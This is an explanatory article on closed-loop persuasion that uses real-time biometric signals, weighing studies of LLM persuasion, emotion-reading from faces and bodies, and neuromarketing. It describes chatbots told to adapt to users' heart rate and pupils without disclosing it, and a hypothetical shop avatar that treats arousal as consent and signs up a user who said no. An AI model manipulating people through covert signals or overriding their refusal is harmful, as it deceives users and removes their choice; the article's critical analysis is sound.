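# Closed-loop manipulation using real-time biometric feedback

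## What is a closed persuasion loop, and what does it need to work?

Closed-loop manipulation using real-time biometric feedback is a form of influence in which a computer system measures a person's bodily reactions during an encounter and uses them to choose what to say or show next. It can measure gaze, pupil size, heart rate, sweating, facial expression and voice. Virtual-reality headsets, watches and earbuds already carry some of these sensors, and a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a new reply for every turn of a conversation. A seller who combined them could check a customer's reactions before each reply. One worry is that the seller could pressure customers using information they never chose to reveal. Another is that the system could act on a person's bodily reactions instead of their stated answer. If someone says no while their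 heart is racing, whoever builds the system has to decide which of the two it follows.

### The thermostat

A closed loop is a process that measures the effect of each action and uses the measurement to choose the next one. The standard example in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such loops, is a household thermostat. If a homeowner sets it to 20 degrees, that setting is the reference. The house is the system under control, the thermometer is the sensor, and the thermostat is the controller. The thermostat subtracts the measured temperature from the reference, and the difference, called the error, determines what the heater does. At 17 degrees the error is three degrees, so the heater runs until the house reaches 20 and the error is zero. The thermometer keeps taking readings throughout, and the thermostat recalculates the error after each one.

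A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs for two hours every morning, however warm or cold the house is. To set the timer well, the homeowner would have to know how fast the walls lose heat and what the weather will do. A thermostat works without this information because it corrects its errors a few minutes later. For the same reason, a closed loop is attractive to a persuader, who rarely knows in advance what will move a particular stranger.

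### From the house to the person

*The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) applies the thermostat's feedback loop to a person, who takes the place of the house. Louis Rosenberg, a virtual-reality pioneer and chief scientist of the company Unanimous AI, wrote the paper for a workshop on generative AI. He describes a loop of four steps in which the system influences an individual user, senses the user's reaction as it happens, adjusts its tactics to persuade better, and repeats the process. Rosenberg acknowledges that people ordinarily call this conversation. The parts of the thermostat carry over as follows.

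| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Persuading a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | The temperature the homeowner sets | The agenda of a third party, such as a sponsor or a state |
| System | The house | The user |
| Sensor | A thermometer | Microphones, cameras and the sensors in a headset |
| Measurement | Temperature | Words, tone of voice, facial expression, gaze, pupils, heart rate |
| Controller | The thermostat | A conversational AI agent |
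| Action | More or less heat | The next thing the agent says or shows |

The two cases differ most in who sets the reference. In a house, the person who sets it also lives with the result, but in Rosenberg's loop an outsider sets it, and the user may not know it exists.

Rosenberg gives an example in a companion paper, *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023). A user sits in a virtual coffeehouse and overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple are computer-generated, and the system has chosen their age, clothes and manner of speaking to appeal to this user. If the user's pupils widen when the talk turns to horsepower, the couple say more about performance. If the user's blood pressure rises when they mention self-driving, they drop the subject. Wider pupils and higher blood pressure can both be signs of physiological arousal, but Rosenberg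 treats one as interest and the other as dislike without explaining how the system would know the difference.

Rosenberg answers the objection that human salespeople already read their customers. He says that machines will detect facial movements and changes of complexion too slight for a human observer, that platforms will record which arguments work on whom, and that developers will train the agents in sales technique. In *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, he describes how the agent adjusts by working out whether a user's resistance is factual or emotional and shaping its counter-argument to match. Rosenberg (2026) turns to smart glasses, pendants and earbuds. He writes that a tool amplifies what its user puts in, while a device that also whispers advice forms a control loop around its wearer. He wants regulators to forbid the use of such loops for persuasion.

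All of this is warning and argument, written mostly in the future tense. Rosenberg did not build a loop or measure whether anyone changed their mind. He has had the idea for a long time, though, and his references include a patent application on conversational advertising that he filed in 2005. The diagram is useful because it makes his claim specific enough to check, since the loop works only if each box in it does.

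### Adverts, conversations and bodies

A fixed advert, such as a poster, is an open loop because it stays the same whether the passer-by smiles or scowls. Online sellers closed the loop some time ago by using clicks. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) described persuasion profiles, which record the kinds of appeal that a user tends to go along with. A system can build the profile from a questionnaire or from what the user does. If a customer buys when stock is running low and ignores bestseller labels, the shop can show them more low-stock notices.

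Written replies give a persuader faster and more informative feedback than clicks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked adults in the UK how far they agreed with a political statement, before and after an attempt to persuade them. Some participants read a 200-word message written by a language model, while others talked with the model for two to ten turns. Conversation shifted opinion by 2.94 percentage points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more persuasive) and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more persuasive). Feedback may not account for the whole gain, because the average conversation lasted nine minutes and so contained far more argument than a 200-word message can. Prompting strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. Still, a loop with no sensor except the keyboard is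 already strong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

People who type or speak to such a system can choose what they tell it. They can lie, stall, change the subject or say nothing. A loop that runs on involuntary signals takes that choice away. An involuntary signal is a bodily reaction that a person does not choose and can hardly suppress, such as a widening pupil or a change in heart rate. Gaze is only partly involuntary, because people can look away on purpose but do not plan most of their glances.

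These signals mostly reflect arousal. Psychologists usually describe affect, a person's felt emotional state, along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Arousal runs from sleepy to alert in the classic model that *There is no happiness in positive affect* reviews. Excitement and distress are both high in arousal but far apart in valence. Researchers often measure arousal by asking people how they feel, but a headset can measure only the body. In this bodily sense, arousal means how activated the body is, whatever the cause and whether or not the feeling is pleasant.

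Engineers built loops of this kind well before anyone proposed using them to sell things. Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade (2016), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, trace them to NASA in the 1990s. Researchers there recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while operators worked through simulated flying tasks. When the signal suggested that an operator's engagement was slipping, the system switched off some of the automation so that the operator had to take over. Ewing and colleagues applied the scheme to the computer game Tetris. Their design raises the difficulty when the player's EEG suggests boredom, lowers it when the EEG suggests overload, and otherwise leaves the game alone. The loop requires no deliberate input beyond playing the game. Spelt and colleagues (2022), in *Physiology-based personalization of persuasive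 technology*, then proposed the same sort of loop for persuasion. One version adapts to a person's state, and another adapts to how the person's body reacts.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a working closed persuasion loop for *Sensed but Not Told*. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and eye cameras and argued aloud with a chatbot that took the opposite side on a topic of their choice. For each turn, the system calculated how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied, then passed these figures and the participant's resting averages to the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to infer the participant's state, choose a tone to suit it, and never mention the signals.

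### What the loop needs

A persuasion loop that uses biometric feedback needs a signal that arrives in time, several messages to choose from, an objective, and some link between the signal and the outcome the persuader wants.

Timing is probably the easiest of these requirements to meet. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026) reviews 27 systems that sense a bodily signal, classify the person's mental state and intervene, in fields such as driving, teaching and rehabilitation. Only a third of the studies reported a delay, which ranged from 15 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds. Even the longest delay is short enough for a sales talk, though it may be slow for catching a driver who is nodding off. A timely reading can still be hard to attribute to a cause. Wei and colleagues measured from the moment the chatbot's message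 appeared until the participant had sent a reply, so each measurement combines the reaction to the argument with the effort of answering it.

Persuasion loops used to be limited by how many messages people could write. A language model removes that limit, but only if its candidate replies differ enough for the choice to matter. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had a chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn. A second model, which they had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief, then picked the draft it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for open-source models, but only by about 0.63 for the big developers' own models. The team suspects that the developers' models produced drafts that were too similar.

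A persuasion loop needs an objective, which determines which way the controller pushes. Sensors do not supply one, as a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues shows. Four researchers judged a chatbot's replies without knowing how they had been produced. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both bodily data and an instruction to use it, compared with 38 when it had only the instruction and 7 when it had only the data. The judges could tell that the replies differed, but the test did not check whether the model had read anyone's emotions correctly. A sale is also an awkward objective for a control loop, because a customer either buys or does not. When a cold house is heated, the error shrinks gradually, but a persuader has no partial sale to measure between turns. It needs some other measure of progress, and bodily signals are a tempting choice.

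A closed persuasion loop depends on the link between what it measures and what the seller wants to influence. The comparison with a thermostat is weakest here, because a thermostat measures the temperature the homeowner cares about, while a headset measures pupils and pulse and the seller cares about a purchase. Ewing and colleagues warn that a loop works poorly if the connection between the measure and the mental state behind it is tenuous. Before they let EEG control anything, they tested that connection with twenty people who each played six three-minute games. They also decided against cardiovascular measures, partly because blood pressure responds to motivation, mental effort and physical effort at once.

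The link between a biometric signal and liking can even reverse from one product to another. *Reviewing Physiological Measures of Implicit Consumer Response to Food* lists studies in which skin response, a measure of sweating, fell with liking when people tasted beers and juices, but rose with liking for sweet gums and for solutions of sugar and caffeine. A seller whose system assumed the wrong direction would make changes that reduced liking instead of increasing it.

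A persuader doesn't necessarily have to read emotions correctly. Vogl (2026), writing about pilots in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, allows that a system can predict the event that matters directly from the measurements, without identifying any mental state, as long as someone has validated the predictions separately. A seller with enough recorded sales could try the same, relying only on a correlation between bodily patterns and purchases, without knowing whether customers had been thrilled or flustered. How much the sensors can detect, and how well their measurements predict purchases, are empirical questions.

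### Feedback or authority

Vogl also argues that even with sound measurements and a good forecast, stepping in might not help, and the system might not have the authority to do it. In aviation, that authority comes from limits that people set when they design the system, and a more confident estimate does not widen them.

In persuasion, the corresponding distinction is between two ways a system can use the same biometric reading. It can use the reading as feedback to help choose the next message, while still relying on the person's words to determine whether they have agreed. Or it can treat the reading as the authority on what the person wants or has agreed to, even when they say otherwise.

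Suppose an animated avatar in a virtual shop offers a user a monthly subscription. The user says "no, thank you", and in the same few seconds the headset detects a raised heart rate and a long look at the offer. The user may be tempted. They may also be checking the price, feel awkward about refusing a friendly face, or have just stood up. The raised heart rate shows arousal, but not its valence (whether the feeling is positive or negative).

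If the system treats the signal as feedback, it keeps the user's answer recorded as "declined" but can still use the reading to choose what to do next. The avatar might end the conversation because the user seems strained, or explain the price once in case the long look meant confusion. It might also use the feedback harmfully, by offering a discount while the user's heart is still beating fast.

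If the system treats the biometric signal as authority to act, it records the user as "interested" and keeps the offer open. In a cruder design, the avatar starts a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription, and the company records an agreement that the user never gave.

The two designs can look identical from the outside for a while, because either might produce a second pitch. They differ in when a refusal counts. Under feedback, the user has declined from the first "no", whatever their heart rate, and any further pitch is an attempt to change that answer. Under authority, the refusal counts only once the user's heart rate slows and their eyes move off the offer, and few people can slow their own heart rate on request.

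## What can sensors tell about a person from moment to moment?

The headset in the virtual shop supplied two readings, a raised heart rate and a long look at the offer. Pupil size, sweating, facial movement and voice would give the system four more, and scalp electrodes could add brain activity. For each signal, a persuader needs to know how soon it changes after an event and what else could have changed it. The delays below are rough figures for a healthy adult sitting still.

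| Signal | How a system measures it | First change after an event | What drives it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Infrared cameras in a headset or under a screen follow the eyes | About 0.2 seconds | Eye muscles, under the influence of attention and the task in hand | Moving or bright objects, page layout, reading, manners |
| Pupil diameter | The same cameras measure the width of the pupil | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for light, 0.5 to 1 second for effort or arousal | Two muscles in the iris | Light, viewing distance, mental effort, tiredness, medicines |
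| Heart rate | A light in a watch, earbud or headset tracks blood under the skin, or a camera tracks faint colour changes in the face | One to several seconds | The heart's pacemaker, which nerves speed up or slow down | Exertion, posture, breathing, speech, caffeine, illness |
| Skin conductance | Two electrodes, usually on the hand or wrist, pass a tiny current through the skin | One to three seconds, with the peak later | Sweat glands | Heat, humidity, hand movement, deep breaths, loose electrodes |
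| Facial movement | A camera with software, or electrodes over the muscles | Under a second | Facial muscles, which people can partly control | Speech, chewing, concentration, politeness, company |
| Voice | A microphone records pitch, loudness, speed and pauses | None until the person speaks | Breathing and tension in the vocal folds | Background noise, colds, accent, distance from the microphone |

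### Matching a reading to its cause

The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body without conscious effort, controls the pupils, the heart and the sweat glands. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action and its parasympathetic branch calms it down. Both act on the heart, so a pulse can quicken because the sympathetic branch has become more active or the parasympathetic branch less active. Only the sympathetic branch drives the sweat glands in the palm, so researchers often prefer skin conductance as a measure of arousal, although it responds slowly.

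In a sales talk, the delay makes it hard to tell which statement caused a response. Suppose the avatar names the price four seconds into its pitch and mentions a free trial at six seconds. If the user's skin conductance starts to climb at seven seconds, the price could have caused the rise after a three-second delay, or the free trial after a one-second delay. A laboratory researcher can leave long gaps between pictures, show dozens of them, and average the responses so that unrelated fluctuations cancel out. In a conversation, the avatar says each sentence once, and the next one follows almost immediately.

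Some devices also discard detail. In the headset that Wei and colleagues used, the eye cameras reported pupil size 120 times a second, but the software released a heart-rate figure only once a second. That is enough to show whether someone's pulse rose during a long reply, but too coarse for heart-rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. Wei and colleagues treat their readings as ambiguous hints about context, not as direct measurements of emotion.

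Light is the worst problem for pupil measurements. Going from a bright room to a dark one can change the pupil by several millimetres, while mental effort or excitement usually changes it by a fraction of a millimetre. In Rosenberg's coffeehouse, the user's pupils might widen at the word "horsepower" because a dark car has just filled the view. A headset can correct for some of this because its software controls the display's brightness. Speech causes a similar problem for the pulse. The heart speeds up slightly on each breath in and slows on each breath out, and people breathe differently when they talk, so a person's heart rate will vary while they argue aloud, whatever they feel.

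Readings also differ between people. One person's resting heart rate may be 55 beats a minute and another's 85, and some people's skin conductance hardly responds to anything. Systems usually correct for this by recording a resting baseline and measuring only changes from it. This removes the stable differences between people, but a cup of coffee or a hot room can still shift the readings during a session.

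### Looking longer at the unwanted option

Gaze seems the easiest signal to interpret, because people tend to look at what interests them. When they choose between two things, they tend to look longer at the one they go on to pick. Saito, Nouchi and colleagues (2017), in *Gaze Bias in Preference Judgments by Younger and Older Adults*, tested whether this still happens when people must pick the option they like less. They showed pairs of computer-generated faces to adults in their early twenties and adults aged 65 to 74, and tracked their eyes until they pressed a button. Participants chose the more attractive face in one task and the less attractive face in another. The researchers paired faces that other observers had found about equally attractive.

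In both tasks, participants' eyes drifted towards the face they were about to choose. When they were choosing the more attractive face, the likelihood that they were looking at it rose to 80% among younger adults and 77% among older adults by the time they pressed the button, compared with 50% by chance. When they were choosing the less attractive face, it rose to 70% in both groups. After the first glance at each face, participants spent more time looking at the one they eventually chose, and the difference was larger when they were choosing the less attractive face.

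The study had usable data from only 34 people, and the faces were not very attractive, averaging 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 7. The same bias also appears in judgements unrelated to liking. When Saito and colleagues asked which face looked more like the participant's own, gaze again moved towards the chosen face. In *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues (2017) asked 21 students either which of two faces they preferred or which was rounder. The students looked longer at the face they eventually chose, and the researchers found no difference in this bias between the two questions.

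Onuma and colleagues also found that the bias was absent while students looked at the first face and appeared when they moved on to the second and could compare the two. They estimated by regression that students' look at the second face was about 15% shorter when they went on to reject it. Another experiment, with pictures of wine and snacks, showed the same pattern.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Shimojo and his colleagues proposed that looking and liking reinforce each other, so that gaze helps to create a preference. Onuma and colleagues' results better fit a rival explanation, that people look longer at whatever best answers the question they have in mind. If so, a system that knows the question can use gaze to guess the answer shortly before the person gives it. But the system in the virtual shop does not know the question. The user may be wondering whether they would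 enjoy the subscription or how hard it would be to cancel, and either question would keep their eyes on the offer.

### How often angry people scowl

Software that reads faces has to infer feelings from muscle movements. Researchers describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which breaks any expression into numbered movements called action units. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows, and action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. FACS does not link action units to emotions, so someone has to add rules, such as that lowered brows mean anger. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies of how people respond to consumer products, found that researchers applied such rules inconsistently and sometimes in ways that did not agree with FACS.

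*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for rules of this kind. It examined whether people usually make the expression when they have the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity). The largest analysis it cites covers 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

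Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, has given two figures for how often people scowl when they are angry. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes her as saying about 25% of the time. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises a later magazine feature in which the figure is about 35% for people in the United States. On either figure, a system that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

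Software that labelled every scowl as anger would raise false alarms, because people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Barrett and colleagues could not estimate how common this is, since most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its emotion. That rate can greatly affect the software's accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that shoppers are angry for 100 minutes out of every 1,000 and scowl during 30 of those. If they also scowl during a tenth of the other 900 minutes, the software would be wrong for 90 of the 120 scowling minutes, or three-quarters of them.

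Smiles are no easier to read. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 judo fighters gave a Duchenne smile just after winning a match. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. A shopper who smiles while turning down a friendly avatar may only be polite.

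People come closer to the standard expressions when they pose for a camera, so software trained on posed photographs may learn what people think anger looks like rather than how angry people look. Even good actors do not consistently make the standard expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately reliable and specific expressions for three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise). Other people also judged the actors' emotions differently depending on whether they had seen the scenario.

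Faces still carry some information. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but they think the meaning of an expression depends heavily on the situation. Software might also do better if it stopped looking for six stock expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But finding patterns across thousands of videos is much easier than deciding what one shopper feels at the moment the avatar mentions a price.

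### The search for emotional fingerprints

Almost anyone can fake a smile, but very few people can make their palms sweat at will, so the body might seem a better guide to emotion than the face. A long-standing theory holds that each emotion has its own pattern of heart rate, breathing and sweating, as distinctive as a fingerprint. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested this theory in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* by pooling 202 laboratory studies in which experimenters provoked emotions in adults, for example with films or harassment, and measured how far the body departed from its resting state.

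Siegel and colleagues express each change as an effect size, *d*, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation (how widely the readings are spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives some of their results. "Unclear" marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

| Emotion provoked | Heart rate | Diastolic blood pressure | Skin-conductance responses |
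|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.14 (unclear) | 0.61 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.07 (unclear) | Too few studies | 0.48 |
| Neutral | 0.21 (unclear) | 0.21 (unclear) | 0.15 (unclear) |

None of the changes Siegel and colleagues measured was specific to a single emotion. Rosenberg's coffeehouse system treats rising blood pressure as a sign of dislike, yet diastolic pressure (the lower number in a blood-pressure reading) rose almost as much in happiness as in anger. Skin responses rose by similar amounts in all five emotions. Breathing rate came closest to being specific to anger, with an effect of 1.47, but it also rose in fear, and the results for both emotions varied greatly between studies.

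Combining the measurements did not help much. Siegel and colleagues trained software to sort the results by emotion, using the whole pattern of bodily changes. It recognised anger fairly often, but labelled other emotions as anger almost as often. They also had an algorithm group the results without the emotion labels, and the groups had almost no relation to the emotions.

Supporters of the fingerprint theory can argue that a film clip in a laboratory produces only a mild emotion, and that the patterns would emerge in real life. Siegel and colleagues found that the method of provoking the emotion explained little of the variation between results. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because experimenters cannot ethically arrange the betrayals and accidents that provoke the strongest emotions. An average over many people also cannot rule out that one individual has a stable pattern,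 which a watch might detect after several months of data. On the other hand, the true effects for anger, happiness and sadness may be smaller than those in the table, because journals more readily publish striking results.

Skin-conductance responses rose in every emotional condition but showed no clear rise in the neutral one. A skin sensor can therefore give a persuader some indication that a person is stirred up, although the reading is about the same whether they are delighted or disgusted.

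### Other people and other places

Most research on facial expression comes from wealthy, urban societies. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured spontaneous facial movement during emotions in small, remote societies. Researchers had instead shown people photographs and asked what the faces meant. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw anger or a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks give for fear. An avatar that backed off whenever it detected this face might be responding to something other than fear.

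Errors can also fall unequally on groups within one country. The Decoder describes a study by Lauren Rhue in which emotion-recognition software judged Black NBA players to be angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. Sensors can also cause unequal errors, because darker skin absorbs more of the light that optical heart-rate sensors use, which weakens the signal. Software that infers feelings from vocal pitch may mistake a regional accent for a mood.

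Workplaces already use such software, but users have little to check its output against. The journalist Ellen Cushing ran MorphCast on her face during a meeting with her boss, and it labeled her mostly "amused," "determined" and "interested." Those labels could plausibly describe how she felt, but they also match what an employee would want her face to show in front of her boss.

The largest field trial of the underlying theory used human observers rather than sensors. In 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration began training airport staff to pick out potential terrorists using 94 criteria, including microexpressions, which are facial expressions lasting a fraction of a second. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* puts the cost at 900 million dollars by 2013. According to the article, the agency deployed the programme without scientific validation, it led to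 racial profiling, and there is no evidence that the training works. A camera could catch brief movements that a tired officer would miss, but its users would still need some reason to believe that the movements reveal an intention.

### Steering with the wrong label

All these failures occur in inferring a named emotion from a signal. A persuasion loop can skip that step because it only needs to determine which message works better when the signal is high and which works better when it is low.

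Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all shoppers have a fast pulse. A discount persuades 12% of those shoppers and 6% of the others. A longer explanation persuades 8% of the shoppers with a fast pulse and 10% of the others. If the seller uses one message for everybody, either one sells to 9% of shoppers. If the system offers the discount to people with a fast pulse and the explanation to the rest, it sells to 11%. Decision theorists call the difference the value of the information, and for a signal *s* and a choice of message *a* it is

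value of the signal = average over *s* of [ max over *a* of P(sale | *a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of P(sale | *a*)

P(sale | *a*, *s*) is the probability of a sale given the message *a* and the signal *s*. The first term is 11% and the second is 9%, so using the signal adds two sales per hundred shoppers.

This calculation does not depend on identifying emotions. The software could wrongly label every shopper with a fast pulse "angry", and sales would still rise to 11% as long as it used the label consistently. Confounds such as exertion reduce the gain because they add people to the fast-pulse group for reasons unrelated to the pitch, but they do not necessarily eliminate it.

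The signal can help choose a message only if the best message depends on it. If the discount worked better on everyone, a customer's pulse might still help the seller predict who was likely to buy, but it wouldn't change what the avatar should say. The pattern also has to hold for new customers. A rule learned from people sitting at home may fail with people walking around a shop, or with a whole group of customers who were missing from the data.

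The chatbot that Wei and colleagues built may have steered people without reading their emotions accurately. Participants moved further towards its position in conversations where it received their heart-rate and pupil data, but the researchers never tested whether it read emotions correctly. Those were also the only conversations in which they instructed the chatbot to adapt, so the instruction may have produced some or all of the difference.

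## How well do bodily measures predict what people will buy?

A seller can tolerate a wrong emotional label only if the underlying reading is related to buying. Neuromarketers look for that relationship by showing people adverts, packaging or film trailers and recording their gaze, heart rate, sweating, facial movements or brain activity. They then advise clients on what to run. *Analyzing motivating functions of consumer behavior* lists Microsoft, Disney and Philips among the large companies that have looked into such tools, and Frito-Lay, Yahoo and PayPal among those that have tested adverts with them.

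The case for using brain and body sensors starts with the weaknesses of surveys. People give answers that make them look good, and they often cannot say why they like something. *The influence of television content on advertisement* says the sensors give "unbiased access" to consumers' reactions, but this overstates their reliability because they also respond to coffee and warm rooms. *Consumer Behaviour to Be Considered in Advertising* says the tools will help advertisers find and fix the parts of an advert that put people off.

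Enthusiasts tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a bodily measure rises and falls with how much people like an advert (correlation). The second is that the measure forecasts what people will buy (prediction). The third, which a closed persuasion loop depends on, is that a seller who acts on the measure in real time will sell more than one who ignores it (control).

### Six methods, the same adverts

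Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) compared six methods on the same 37 television adverts. A group of 186 people watched the adverts and answered questions, such as how much they liked each one and how likely they were to buy the product, and some also did a sorting task meant to reveal automatic associations. Three other groups of about thirty people each watched the same adverts. The first had eye tracking and sensors for heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, the second wore EEG caps, and the third lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in the brain.

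The team also had market data for 26 of the adverts, which they used to estimate each advert's elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the company shows the advert 1% more. Among adverts with a clear positive effect, the average elasticity was 0.14, so 10% more advertising raised sales by about 1.4%.

The survey answers were by far the best predictors of elasticity. They and differences between the companies together accounted for about 54% of the variation between adverts. Venkatraman and colleagues added the other methods to the survey one at a time. The percentages below are adjusted *R*², a measure of fit that penalises a model for every extra variable, so it falls when the added variables improve the fit too little. The *p*-value is the chance of an improvement at least that large if the added measures were useless.

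| Added to the survey | People measured | Variation explained (survey alone: about 54%) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting task | 58 | 58% | 0.47 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | 50% | 0.39 |
| EEG | 29 | 52% | 0.40 |
| fMRI | 29 | 86% | 0.01 |
| Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 29 | 38% | 0.95 |

The measures that a watch could plausibly collect did worst. Only fMRI clearly improved on asking people, mostly through activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in anticipating rewards, but it requires a brain scanner and so is impractical while people shop. Eye tracking and EEG predicted elasticity moderately well when the researchers left the survey out, so they probably captured some of the same information as the survey answers.

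Heart rate correlated with viewers' survey answers but did not improve the forecast of sales. Adverts that slowed viewers' hearts more, which psychologists take as a sign of attention, tended to be better liked (a correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to raise people's stated intention to buy (0.46). Skin conductance did not correlate with any of the survey answers.

I would not lean too hard on any single row of the table.

 

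Venkatraman and colleagues estimated the fMRI model's 19 coefficients from 26 adverts, then judged the model by how well it fitted those same adverts rather than new ones. Correcting for the five comparisons raises the model's *p*-value to just over the usual cut-off of 0.05. The comparison may also put the sensors at a disadvantage, because 186 people filled in the survey and only 29 wore the heart and skin sensors. The researchers averaged each reading over the full 30 seconds, which they concede could have hidden a brief reaction to one scene.

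*Beyond Self-Report*, a 2018 review of physiological and brain measures in consumer research, also concludes that survey answers had the strongest effect in this experiment. It cites other work in which EEG helped to predict behaviour even after allowing for what people said. *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (2015) also argues that neural measures are worth having only if they improve on conventional ones, and reports that EEG predicted both viewers' preferences and the films' commercial success. Brain recordings may therefore add something to a survey, but the case for measuring pulse and sweat is much weaker.

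### Smiles and sales

Webcams are far cheaper than scanners, and viewers can use them at home. *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, by McDuff, Kaliouby and colleagues, used software to code over 12,000 facial responses from 1,223 people to 170 adverts, frame by frame. A summary of the same name by iMotions, which sells sensor software, presents the results as evidence that observers can predict an advert's impact from viewers' reactions. But the outcomes were the viewers' own ratings of how much they liked the advert and how likely they were to buy the product, which the researchers got by asking them, as a company could.

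McDuff also tried to predict actual sales, using data from the food company Mars. *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales* (Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues, 2017) describes the results as mixed. In one analysis, facial responses predicted sales better than surveys did only after the researchers discarded the half of the adverts with average sales. In another, predictions across four product categories were close to chance until the researchers dropped one category. Facial responses and surveys were then each moderately accurate, and combining them was more accurate than using either alone.

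Szirtes and colleagues then tried to predict sales themselves, using 147 Mars adverts and 18,793 people in six countries. Mars had compared the purchases of people who had seen each advert with those of people who had not. The researchers' software tracked smiles, surprise, disgust and head movement, and their model looked at how these changed in the last few seconds of each advert. Given one advert with high sales and one with low sales, the model ranked them correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers tested it on a product category or country it had not been trained on, the figure fell to 61% for confectionery and 53% for Russia.

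Oddly, adverts whose endings produced more "disgust" tended to sell better, which would be a poor guide to what an advertiser should do next. Szirtes and colleagues also seem to have chosen their signals and time window using all the adverts, including those they later used for testing, which would make the result look better than it is. They left survey answers out of their model, so their figures cannot show how much a webcam adds to a questionnaire.

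### One viewer and a crowd

Szirtes and colleagues had usable recordings from an average of 164 viewers per advert, and they combined these into a single score. That helps enormously, because one viewer's sneeze or bad mood hardly affects the total. Suppose that a good advert raises some facial measure by *d* standard deviations compared with a bad one, and that viewers vary independently around the average in a bell curve. If good and bad adverts are equally common, the chance of telling which kind people have just watched is

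accuracy = Φ(*d*√*n* / 2)

where *n* is the number of viewers and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a small effect of *d* = 0.2, one viewer's face gives the right answer 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The average of 164 faces gives it 90% of the time. (The real model managed 74%, since averaging removes the noise between viewers but cannot tighten a loose connection between smiling and buying.)

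An advertiser choosing between two films needs only the average response of a crowd, but the avatar in the virtual shop must respond to one customer and cannot first average her measurements with those of 163 others. Even if bodily measures ranked adverts perfectly by sales, a company could use the ranking to choose which advert to broadcast, but not to predict which viewers would buy.

In *From Emotion to Action* (2025), Tecău, Maican and colleagues used a wearable device to record the skin conductance of 63 people, 45 of them women, as they viewed AI-generated images about the environmental effects of electronics, food, transport and cosmetics. Each image appeared with a positive message, a negative message or no message, usually for five seconds. Average arousal differed clearly by topic and was highest for electronics. But people differed so much from one another that the researchers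 found it hard to predict how a particular person would respond at a particular moment.

Tecău and colleagues failed to predict sweat, and they did not record any consumer choices, although their subtitle refers to an influence on "consumer choices". Even their averages are unreliable, because the results section reports that negative messages about cosmetics raised arousal more than positive ones, while the discussion reports the reverse. They acknowledge that the sample was small.

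### Who pays for the evidence

Five of the six people who wrote the webcam study with the sales data worked for Realeyes, which sells this kind of analysis. They used its emotion software, which was trained on private data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. They also tested a close imitation of McDuff's facial measures on their adverts. It scored 58% on the ranking test, while their own measures scored 70% with the same type of model. McDuff's team had worked with Affectiva, another company in the business. The Realeyes measures may well be better, but this comparison is weak evidence of that because the company was testing a rival's method against its own.

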